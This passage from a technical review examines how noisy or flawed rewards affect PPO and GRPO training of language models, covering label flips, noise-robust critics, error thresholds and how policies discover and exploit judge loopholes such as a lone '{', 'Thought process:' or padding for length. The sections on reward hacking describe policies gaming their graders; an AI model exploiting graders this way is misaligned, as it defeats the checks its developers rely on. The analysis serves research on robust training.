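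The gap of almost 26 points is much larger than tests of reward model accuracy would suggest. Flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF barely changed a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and lowered it by only 8 points on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF. Such tests use a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and moves towards those with the highest scores.

The noisy policy moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL, although smaller reward gaps alone should have kept it closer. The flips must therefore have done more than shrink the gaps. The reward model may have memorised wrong labels and become erratic, scoring a few kinds of response far too high. Rescaling the rewards during PPO could also explain the result, because it would cancel the shrinkage and leave the errors. The paper doesn't separate these explanations or report the spread across repeated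 runs for this comparison.

Artificial flips are simpler than real labelling errors, so Zhang and colleagues also grouped the pairs in HH-RLHF by their loss during reward model training. They called the half with the lowest average loss robust and the half with the highest average loss non-robust. A third group, called ambiguous, was the half whose loss varied most between epochs, so it overlaps with both of the others. They trained a reward model on each group and on the full dataset, then ran PPO with each reward model.

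| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Training on half of the data gave a better policy than training on all of it, on both measures. Some non-robust pairs are clearly mislabelled. In one, the preferred response explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery. In another, it answers a question about what a new cat needs with "What do you want to know?" But a high loss can also mean that a correctly labelled pair is hard to judge. A reward model trained only on the non-robust half still produced a policy that won more often than it lost on harmlessness, which would be surprising if most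 of those labels were wrong. The ambiguous group includes pairs such as two long, similar pizza recipes, where either choice is defensible. On helpfulness, these pairs did more harm than the non-robust ones, so ambiguous pairs may be as much of a problem as mislabelled ones.

### Two reward models that filter each other's data

Discarding the pairs whose labels contradict a reward model's predictions would reinforce the model's mistakes. The model learned from the same noisy labels, so the remaining pairs would include those that fit its existing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead train two reward models at the same time and use each to select data for the other.

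At the start of each epoch, the method sorts all pairs from the largest score gap to the smallest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. For each batch, the first reward model picks the pairs on which its loss is lowest, usually 70% or 80% of the batch, and the second model trains on them. The second model picks pairs for the first in the same way. PPO then uses only the better of the two models.

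After 40% of the HH-RLHF labels had been flipped, the variants reached these accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 67.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other, random order | 72.3% |
| Full method | 74.4% |

Sorting the data accounts for a large part of the gain. The filtering is only moderately better than an ordinary reward model's. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels under the full method, compared with 78% under ordinary training. The benefit on held-out HH-RLHF pairs was also small, 61.1% against 60.0%, though those test labels also contain errors.

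Training two 3-billion-parameter models took 2.6 times as much computation as training one. A single 7-billion-parameter model took about as much computation and, without any added flips, reached 73.0% accuracy, against 77.2% for the two smaller models. The method also needs a rough estimate of the noise rate to decide how many pairs to discard. At a flip rate of 20%, discarding 40% of the pairs lowered accuracy from about 77% to 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate the rate. They report that reward models trained this way produced better PPO policies in dialogue and summarisation, but they tested PPO only at 3 billion parameters.

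### Does the critic absorb noise or spread it?

With enough data, random errors in the reward should average out in the critic's predictions. Several recent methods redesign the critic to make PPO more robust to bad rewards.

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to the critic. The first is an information bottleneck, which compresses the critic's internal description of the text into a small random vector before predicting the return. A penalty limits how much information the vector can carry, to encourage it to keep what predicts the return and drop irrelevant detail. The second change attaches a language model's frozen output layer to the critic and adds losses that train the critic to make confident and accurate token predictions, mainly where it is most uncertain. This is meant to keep the critic's return predictions based on the meaning of the text when the reward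 is unreliable.

The main test used conversations from an assistant that answers phone calls for its user, developed with the phone maker Honor. The policy and the reward model both started from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward model learned from 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o graded the policies on three measures of whether a conversation went well. The averages over the run were:

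| Step | PPO | GRPO | PPO with an improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 83.6% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 48.1% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 52.4% | 39.1% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 48.1% | 36.3% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| End | 40.1% | 36.2% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

VRPO prevented the collapse, but a better reward model alone did not. VRPO still finished below its starting point, though, and ordinary PPO at step 50 had the highest score in the table. Stopping PPO early would have worked at least as well, if the developers had a trustworthy measure of quality for deciding when to stop. PPO also collapsed later than GRPO, which would be consistent with a critic giving some protection.

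Responses grew much longer under PPO and GRPO, while VRPO's average length stayed between 94 and 95. Zhu, Dou and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to the policy exploiting the reward model's preference for length. That preference is a systematic error, so the term "noise" is misleading here. In theory, a better critic shouldn't correct this error. Zheng and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline from the return changes the variance of the gradient but not its expected value. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so PPO would keep increasing length whatever the critic predicted.

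At lower values of $\lambda$ the critic has more influence, because early tokens get most of their advantage from its predictions. A critic that failed to learn that the reward favors length would pass less of that bias on to the policy. VRPO may therefore help by making the critic worse at predicting the faulty reward. It may also just slow the policy down, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would help distinguish these explanations. The direct evidence that VRPO finds the important words is weak. Its 20 tokens with the highest advantages included 26.8% of the keywords GPT-4o picked, compared with 24.0% for PPO, and PPO did better on two of the seven test sets.

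A second experiment comes closer to random error. The model answered each mathematics or science question five times, and its most common answer became the label, right or wrong. With a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven tests was 22.4% before training, 20.6% after PPO, 14.4% after GRPO and 25.1% after VRPO. Most of VRPO's gain over the starting model came from five more correct answers on AIME24, a competition with 30 problems. GRPO did slightly better than PPO with Qwen3-8B, and also with Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics tests, so an ordinary critic doesn't reliably protect against wrong labels. When only 42% of the labels were correct, all the methods made the Llama model worse, though VRPO did so the least.

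### Predicting a range of returns

An ordinary critic predicts one number, so it can't distinguish a state that always leads to a return of 0.5 from one that leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi et al., 2025) has the critic predict 200 quantiles, values that divide the possible returns into equally likely ranges, and averages the predictions of three output heads. Extra losses penalize too wide a spread among the lowest predictions, on the theory that very low returns are often noise. Other losses encourage a wide spread among the highest predictions, so that the policy continues to explore promising responses.

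DVPO computes the usual advantage for each quantile of this distribution and trains the policy only on the average. Every step is linear, so this average is exactly the advantage an ordinary critic would give if it predicted the mean of the quantiles. Any benefit must come from how the extra losses change that mean during training.

On the phone-assistant task, DVPO scored 86.8%, compared with 86.3% before training, 85.2% for PPO and 28.8% for GRPO. PPO scored much higher than its 40.1% at the end of the *VRPO* experiment because Zhu, Xi and colleagues stopped training early, after seeing some methods deteriorate. DVPO's lead over PPO is small, and PPO did better in two of the five subject areas, healthcare and finance. The experiment didn't test whether DVPO would also collapse in a longer run, as PPO did in the *VRPO* experiment.

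The gains on reasoning were larger. After training on science questions with majority-vote labels, average accuracy was 39.6% for DVPO and 37.3% for PPO. Predicting quantiles without most of the extra losses gave only 36.6%, so a distribution alone didn't help. Changing the size of the controlled tails from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 reduced DVPO's accuracy to 37.0% or 37.4%, respectively, and using 100 or 500 quantiles instead of 200 also lowered it. The published settings were the best on the same test questions used to measure the method's success, so some of the advantage may be luck. Zhu, Xi and colleagues warn that the best settings may differ between tasks and that severe reward errors can still cause damage.

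The two papers share a first author, a university (Fudan) and the phone-assistant data. Both *Secrets of RLHF* papers and the work on collaborative reward modeling also come from Fudan researchers. Independent replications would make the case for noise-resistant critics much stronger.

### How random variation destabilises the critic

A team at Berkeley and Princeton approached the problem by asking what goes wrong inside the critic. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, consider the gradient of the critic's loss on one sampled return $R$ from state $s$. For the weights of the critic's output layer, its expected squared size is

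$$\|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\Big]$$

where $h(s)$ is the critic's internal representation of the state. The first term in the brackets is the critic's prediction error, and it shrinks as the critic improves. The second is the variance of the returns, which remains even if the prediction is perfect. Noise leaves the best prediction unchanged, but a well-trained critic gets most of its gradient from noise, and the prompts with the most variable returns dominate each update. If the returns for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 and those for another 0.1, the first contributes nine times as much noise to the squared gradient.

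EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, estimated from 16 or 32 responses. In the example, both prompts would then contribute equally. A minimum on the standard deviation keeps prompts with almost identical returns from receiving enormous weights. EasyPPO also splits each batch into four parts for training the critic. Gradient clipping scales down a whole update when its size exceeds a limit, so one extreme response in a batch of 512 can shrink the contribution of all the others. With four parts, an extreme response affects only its own part of 128. Smaller parts average out less noise, so the team stopped at four.

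The third change concerns responses that hit the length limit before finishing. Developers often remove them because their scores are unreliable, but removing them from the critic's training can make the policy run over the limit more often. Suppose that half the responses finish, with an average score of 0.6, and the rest score 0. A critic trained on all of them predicts 0.3, so a finished response that scores 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.6, which gives the same response an advantage of −0.1, so PPO makes it less likely even though it finished. When Zhou and colleagues removed unfinished responses from both the policy's and the critic's training, nearly all responses eventually ran over the limit. EasyPPO removes unfinished responses only from the policy's updates.

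The experiments used 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on three tasks. EasyPPO's best validation score was 14.8 against 12.9 for PPO on open-ended programming problems, 65.5 against 64.1 on AIME24, and 43.2 against 39.5 on questions that require searching. The difference in stability was larger, as EasyPPO never collapsed and every competing method did on at least one task. Most comparisons rest on a single run, but the team ran the programming experiment three times. None of those EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with ordinary critic training did, even though they also removed unfinished responses from the policy's updates. In a separate test with the batch split into four, removing the noise weighting caused a lasting collapse in otherwise stable training.

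In all of these tasks, a program rather than a learned reward model scored the code or checked the answer, and most of the variation came from real differences between responses to the same prompt. The equation applies to any reward, so random error from an AI judge would increase the variance term, and EasyPPO should limit its effect on the critic. EasyPPO can't correct a reward model that consistently overrates some feature, because the critic learns the average return, which already includes that error. The runs also used $\lambda = 1$; at $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's mistakes would bias the policy as well, so stabilising the critic might help more.

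## How much random error can training withstand?

Researchers can corrupt an exact share of the rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with an answer key or run code against tests. They can't corrupt an exact share of human preferences, because they rarely know which ones were right. Training on rewards that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In these experiments, researchers train a model on the corrupted rewards and measure its real accuracy with the original checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards. Most recent experiments use GRPO, so their results may not apply directly to PPO.

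### The threshold between learning and its reverse

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the rates of these two mistakes, FPR and FNR, into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

$J$ is the probability that a correct answer earns the reward, 1 − FNR, minus the probability that a wrong answer does, FPR. If the checker reverses every verdict with the same probability $e$, then $J = 1 - 2e$, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

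Rad and colleagues then model GRPO on a single prompt. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, the policy drifts.

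Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the checker has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Then $J = 0.7$. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the overall average is 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average advantage is about +0.7 for a correct answer and −0.7 for a wrong one, so GRPO makes correct answers more likely.

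Suppose the rates are 60% and 50% instead, so $J = -0.1$. Correct answers earn 0.5 on average and wrong ones 0.6. The overall average is again 0.55, but the advantages are about −0.1 for correct answers and +0.1 for wrong ones. GRPO therefore makes wrong answers more likely, and the average reward rises towards 0.6 as accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

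| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 12.8% accuracy, rewards under heavy false negatives are rare and have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.44 under heavy false positives. Dividing by the smaller number gives a stronger signal under heavy false negatives. This benefit shrinks with only eight responses per group, because many groups contain no reward.

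The paper claims that noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, as long as $J$ is positive. Its experiments stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so they don't show that the noisy runs would catch up. The theory implies that catching up could take a very long time, because the remaining error eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if the checker makes no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if it makes any. With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because training settles where the weakened reward balances the penalty.

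The threshold should also apply to PPO, because it depends on which answers receive more reward on average, and subtracting a critic's prediction doesn't change that. Rad and colleagues also find that PPO's clip has no first-order effect when updates are small. But $J$ describes errors that are equally likely for all wrong answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that neither $J$ nor the overall error rate predicts what happens when errors follow a pattern in the responses.

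### Random flips in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and drew new random errors each time a problem was used. Without added errors, the average score was 89.0%. When they reversed the test results for a whole group of responses at once, the score stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than clean training, so a moderate loss is still possible.

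Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% with individual reversals, 89.1% with group reversals and 90.0% without noise. GRPO's group average explains much of this difference. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, reversing the whole group changes every reward from 0 to 1 and leaves the advantages at zero, but reversing one response gives that wrong answer an advantage of about 2.6. PPO lacks this protection against whole-group errors. Its critic would predict a low reward for a hard problem, so eight undeserved rewards of 1 would reinforce all eight wrong answers.

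Even so, training tolerated considerable noise in the main PPO experiment. Gupta and Joshi describe how Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a chosen share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With half reversed, it didn't learn, as the threshold predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

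PPO's tolerance for 40% reversed rewards doesn't mean that it can tolerate 40% wrong preference labels. A reward model turns errors in its training labels into scores that stay the same each time it reads a response, and PPO has deteriorated late in training with a reward model trained on 30% flipped labels. In RLAIF, the closest match to the reversed-reward experiments is an AI judge whose verdicts vary at random from one reading to the next.

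### Two studies that disagree

Incorrect answer keys are a harder test than random flips because they reward the same wrong answer every time. Two studies from 2026 trained models with GRPO on such keys and reached different conclusions.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles |
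| Wrong labels | The model's own wrong answers, checked again | The model's most common rejected answer |
| Up to 30% wrong | Measurable losses | Close to clean training in most settings |
| Higher rates | 9.8 points lost at 100% | Qwen keeps its gains at 70% in mathematics and science; Llama and graph puzzles degrade from 50% |

Part of the disagreement is about wording. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) measured the loss relative to clean training and found no safe level of noise, but the average loss at 10% wrong labels was only 1.5 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mainly asked whether a model still improved on its starting point. A model can keep most of its gains and still lose a few points to noise.

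Some of the supposedly wrong labels may also be correct. Zhu and Kang began with a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, and found that 8 of the first 20 labels they read were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had failed to recognise some equivalent expressions. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. Rahman and colleagues describe no comparable check. Choosing the most common rejected answer might even favour correct answers, since one in a format that the checker can't read would come up often. If 16.4% of their wrong labels were really correct, the share of wrong labels would be about 59% when the nominal rate was 70%.

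Judging by the training rewards, the two studies also differed in how easily their models produced wrong answers. Zhu and Kang's model earned about 2.5 times as much reward from entirely wrong labels as from clean ones, so the wrong answers must have been easier for it to produce. In most of Rahman and colleagues' runs, reward fell as corruption increased. They had kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, spread evenly across that range where possible. On average, the model would be right in about half of its attempts, and its various wrong answers would share the other half. The correct answer was therefore usually more common at the start than any single wrong one, so clean labels had more influence on training.

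The base model's prior knowledge also matters, but it can't explain the whole conflict, because both studies used Qwen models with extra training in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues found that training on eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by about 30 points. A training set of 2,048 problems with 70% wrong labels still contains about 600 correct labels, so Qwen's ability to learn from it may mostly show that Qwen needs few examples. Llama earned almost the same training reward at every noise level, which suggests that it memorised whatever labels it was given. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did learn at 70% noise after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and on worked solutions.

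Zhu and Kang also tested real mistakes by correcting 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, training with GRPO on the corrected examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Human errors in an answer key can therefore lower accuracy substantially, even for very large models.

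### Wrong answers the model can and can't produce

A wrong label can reward a wrong answer only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the label active in that case and inactive if the policy never gives the answer. With an inactive label, every response scores 0, so GRPO learns nothing from the problem.

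Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems. To create inactive noise, they replaced labels with text the model was unlikely to write. To create active noise, they replaced labels with wrong answers from the model's current responses. Before training, the model's average accuracy over six tests was 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
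| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 problems had usable labels, but the model still gained 11 points, whereas with 90% active noise it finished below its starting point. The differences between 30% and 70% are small, so the share of wrong labels alone poorly predicts how much the noise hurts training.

Early in training, accuracy rose on both correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, presumably because skills learned from the correctly labelled ones also helped with the rest. Accuracy on the mislabelled problems later fell behind. Longer training may therefore help against random flips but do more harm when the same wrong label is repeated.

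Inactive labels are unlikely to be as harmless in PPO. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4, based on similar problems, and every response scores 0, PPO makes all of them less likely, including the correct ones. With a learned reward, an error is inactive as long as the policy never produces the overrated response, but it can become active as training changes what the policy produces.

### When random rewards improve a model

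Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards have $J = 0$, so this gain can't have come from information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

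One explanation is that PPO-style clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that widely used benchmarks had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random or incorrect rewards makes the model retrieve answers it has memorized.

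Formatting may also account for some of the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the wording of the prompt can substantially shift the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models. Zhu and Kang rewarded their model merely for putting an answer in a box, and it did at least as well as when trained on entirely wrong labels. When they used random whole numbers as labels, which is different from giving random rewards, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's.

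The cause of the random-reward gains is still disputed, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to test what a model can already do. Early in a model's pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Correct rewards began to work later. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only during mid-training, a further stage of training on selected data.

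A benchmark gain under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that training tolerated the noise. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards improved the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A noisy run that finished 4 points below the run with correct rewards would have kept 86% of the total gain but less than half of those 7.7 points. Lv and colleagues' PPO result is stronger evidence, because their Qwen model learned with 40% of the rewards reversed but failed to learn with 50%.

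## How does a policy find and exploit flaws in its reward?

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training. Recurring errors can do more harm, because PPO can teach the policy to produce the responses that trigger them. Part of the problem arises even without learning, whenever someone selects responses by an imperfect score.

### Selecting on error

Write the proxy reward of a response as $X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is the error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of $s$, the expected true reward is

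$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of a response's score is expected to be error, so a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. A response is more likely to reach a high score if its error is positive, so the top-scoring responses tend to be overrated.

Under the formula, the expected true reward is lower than the proxy reward but still rises with it. Raising the proxy reward from 3 to 6 raises the expected true reward from 1.5 to 3. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward would add 0.1 points of expected true reward. In the PPO run with 30% flipped labels, however, the gold score fell late in training, which independent Gaussian error alone cannot explain.

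Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, the true reward falls as the proxy rises among the highest-scoring responses.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly and adds 10 undeserved points to the rest, regardless of their quality. The true reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 3 is almost certainly excellent and correctly scored, while one that scores 10 is almost certainly an average response with the extra points, because a true reward of 10 would be ten standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the response with the higher score therefore gives the worse one.

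### Four types of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from a 2018 taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. The examples in the table apply these mechanisms to reward models.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
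|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the true reward plus error, and selection favours positive errors | An answer beats a slightly better one because its score happens to be too high |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks quality in typical responses but not in extreme ones | One apology improves a refusal, and the reward model scores ten apologies higher still |
| Causal | A feature accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be longer, so the policy learns to pad its answers |
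| Adversarial | An agent deliberately manipulates the proxy | The policy works out what its grader checks and writes for the grader |

The length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The paper argues that causal errors should look much like regressional ones in its measurements, because padding doesn't improve an answer but doesn't necessarily make it worse. It also argues that adversarial manipulation should not appear, because the models of the time were too weak for it, and warns that its results might stop holding once models become capable of it.

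PPO can produce the first three types without any such capability. It reinforces whatever scored higher than expected, and the policy gradually moves away from the typical responses, where the reward model was most reliable.

### Sampled, rewarded, reinforced

A flaw affects training only once the policy writes a response that triggers it and the response earns more reward than expected. The update then makes the response more likely, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce it. In the simplest model of this loop, a response with probability $p$ and advantage $A$ changes in one step by

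$$\Delta p = \eta\, p\, A$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, to describe how a trait spreads through a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisier version for language models, with extra terms for the way that reinforcing one response also changes the probability of similar ones.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and an exploit has an advantage of 2. Its probability grows by 10% per step, so it takes about 48 steps to rise from 0.1% to 10%. Growth slows later because the expected reward rises as the exploit spreads, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. The equation also assumes that the policy samples the exploit regularly. With 256 responses per step, an exploit with 0.1% probability appears about once every four steps. One with a probability of one in a million appears about once every 3,900 steps, which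 is longer than many training runs.

The same two quantities seem to predict what happens in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 post-training runs of a language model, predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each one was after supervised fine-tuning and how much the reward favoured it. These predictions were more accurate than those based only on how common the behaviour was at the start. A related equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted on a single run, gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

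### Which loophole comes first?

AI judges accept some absurd answers. When a judge compares a response with a reference solution to a mathematics problem, it may mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. A list of such flaws doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) tested whether this could be predicted by multiplying the policy's propensity, which is the share of its responses that follow a pattern before training, by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying the result by the number of responses per step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the number of undeserved rewards the policy should receive for it in each step at the start of training.

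For example, with 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that makes up 1.2% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.8. The policy should end up exploiting the first pattern, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The researchers studied 14 patterns, including random characters, fake system messages and unsupported claims of correctness. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so exploitation was very unlikely to begin within 300 steps. To make the patterns more common, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and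 4.0% in the third. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how easily the pattern fooled the judge, since the two might otherwise be correlated.

They then trained with GRPO, using one of seven judges as the only reward and no KL penalty. A separate program, hidden from the policy, checked which answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

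The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers seeded just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked them differently. The first pattern exploited was always the one with higher exposure. Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a given pattern would be exploited at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate scored 0.937, so testing the judge alone reveals much of the danger.

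A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier agreed with the true verdicts more often than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

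After one flaw was fixed, the policy mostly exploited another. In four repeated runs, the team used a rule to reject one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of the four. Blocking a pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure predicts only which exploit the policy adopts first. In both runs seeded with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy first adopted "{", which was more common but which the judge accepted less often. As "{" filled most of the responses, the average reward approached the rate at which the judge accepted it. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could have a positive advantage, and "Thought process:" took over before step 300.

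### Why hard prompts matter, and what a critic would change

All the exploitation happened on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on problems that it had solved five to seven times. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones. In GRPO, a rewarded response in a group of eight has an advantage of

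$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. This gives about 1.9 at 20% and 0.7 at 65%. An exploit that succeeds on a hard problem therefore gets a much larger boost.

Failed attempts also affect whether training reinforces a pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the pattern earns more than the average response on hard problems and less on easy ones, so GRPO will on balance reinforce it on hard problems and suppress it on easy ones. In one of the repeated runs, the judge wrongly accepted the pattern selected by exposure 30% of the time, barely above the average acceptance rate of 26%, and the pattern never spread.

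Lyu and colleagues didn't train with PPO, but PPO with a well-trained critic should produce a similar effect. If the critic predicted a reward of about 0.2 on a hard problem and 0.65 on an easy one, a successful exploit would have an advantage of 0.8 on the hard problem and 0.35 on the easy one. The pattern with a 60% acceptance rate would again have a positive average advantage only on the hard problem. If the critic couldn't distinguish hard problems from easy ones, most of this difference would disappear, and exploitation might appear on both.

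PPO may also favour different exploits from GRPO. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a single "{" followed by the end-of-sequence token immediately gets at least 95% of an undeserved reward, while a compliment at the start of a long response gets almost none of it until the critic learns the pattern. PPO should therefore learn very short exploits sooner than those at the start of long responses, whereas GRPO would give both the full advantage.

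The researchers used one small policy and planted the patterns themselves, so the 12 out of 12 result may not hold for flaws that a larger model finds on its own. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, though the gap in advantages remained when the researchers compared problems from one source.

### Length and flattery

Most flaws in learned reward models are much easier to find than a lone "{". Any policy already writes answers of different lengths, so almost every batch contains some that a bias towards length can reward. Applying the replicator equation to all responses at once gives the change in average length $L$ per step:

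$$\Delta \bar{L} = \eta\,\text{Cov}(L, A)$$

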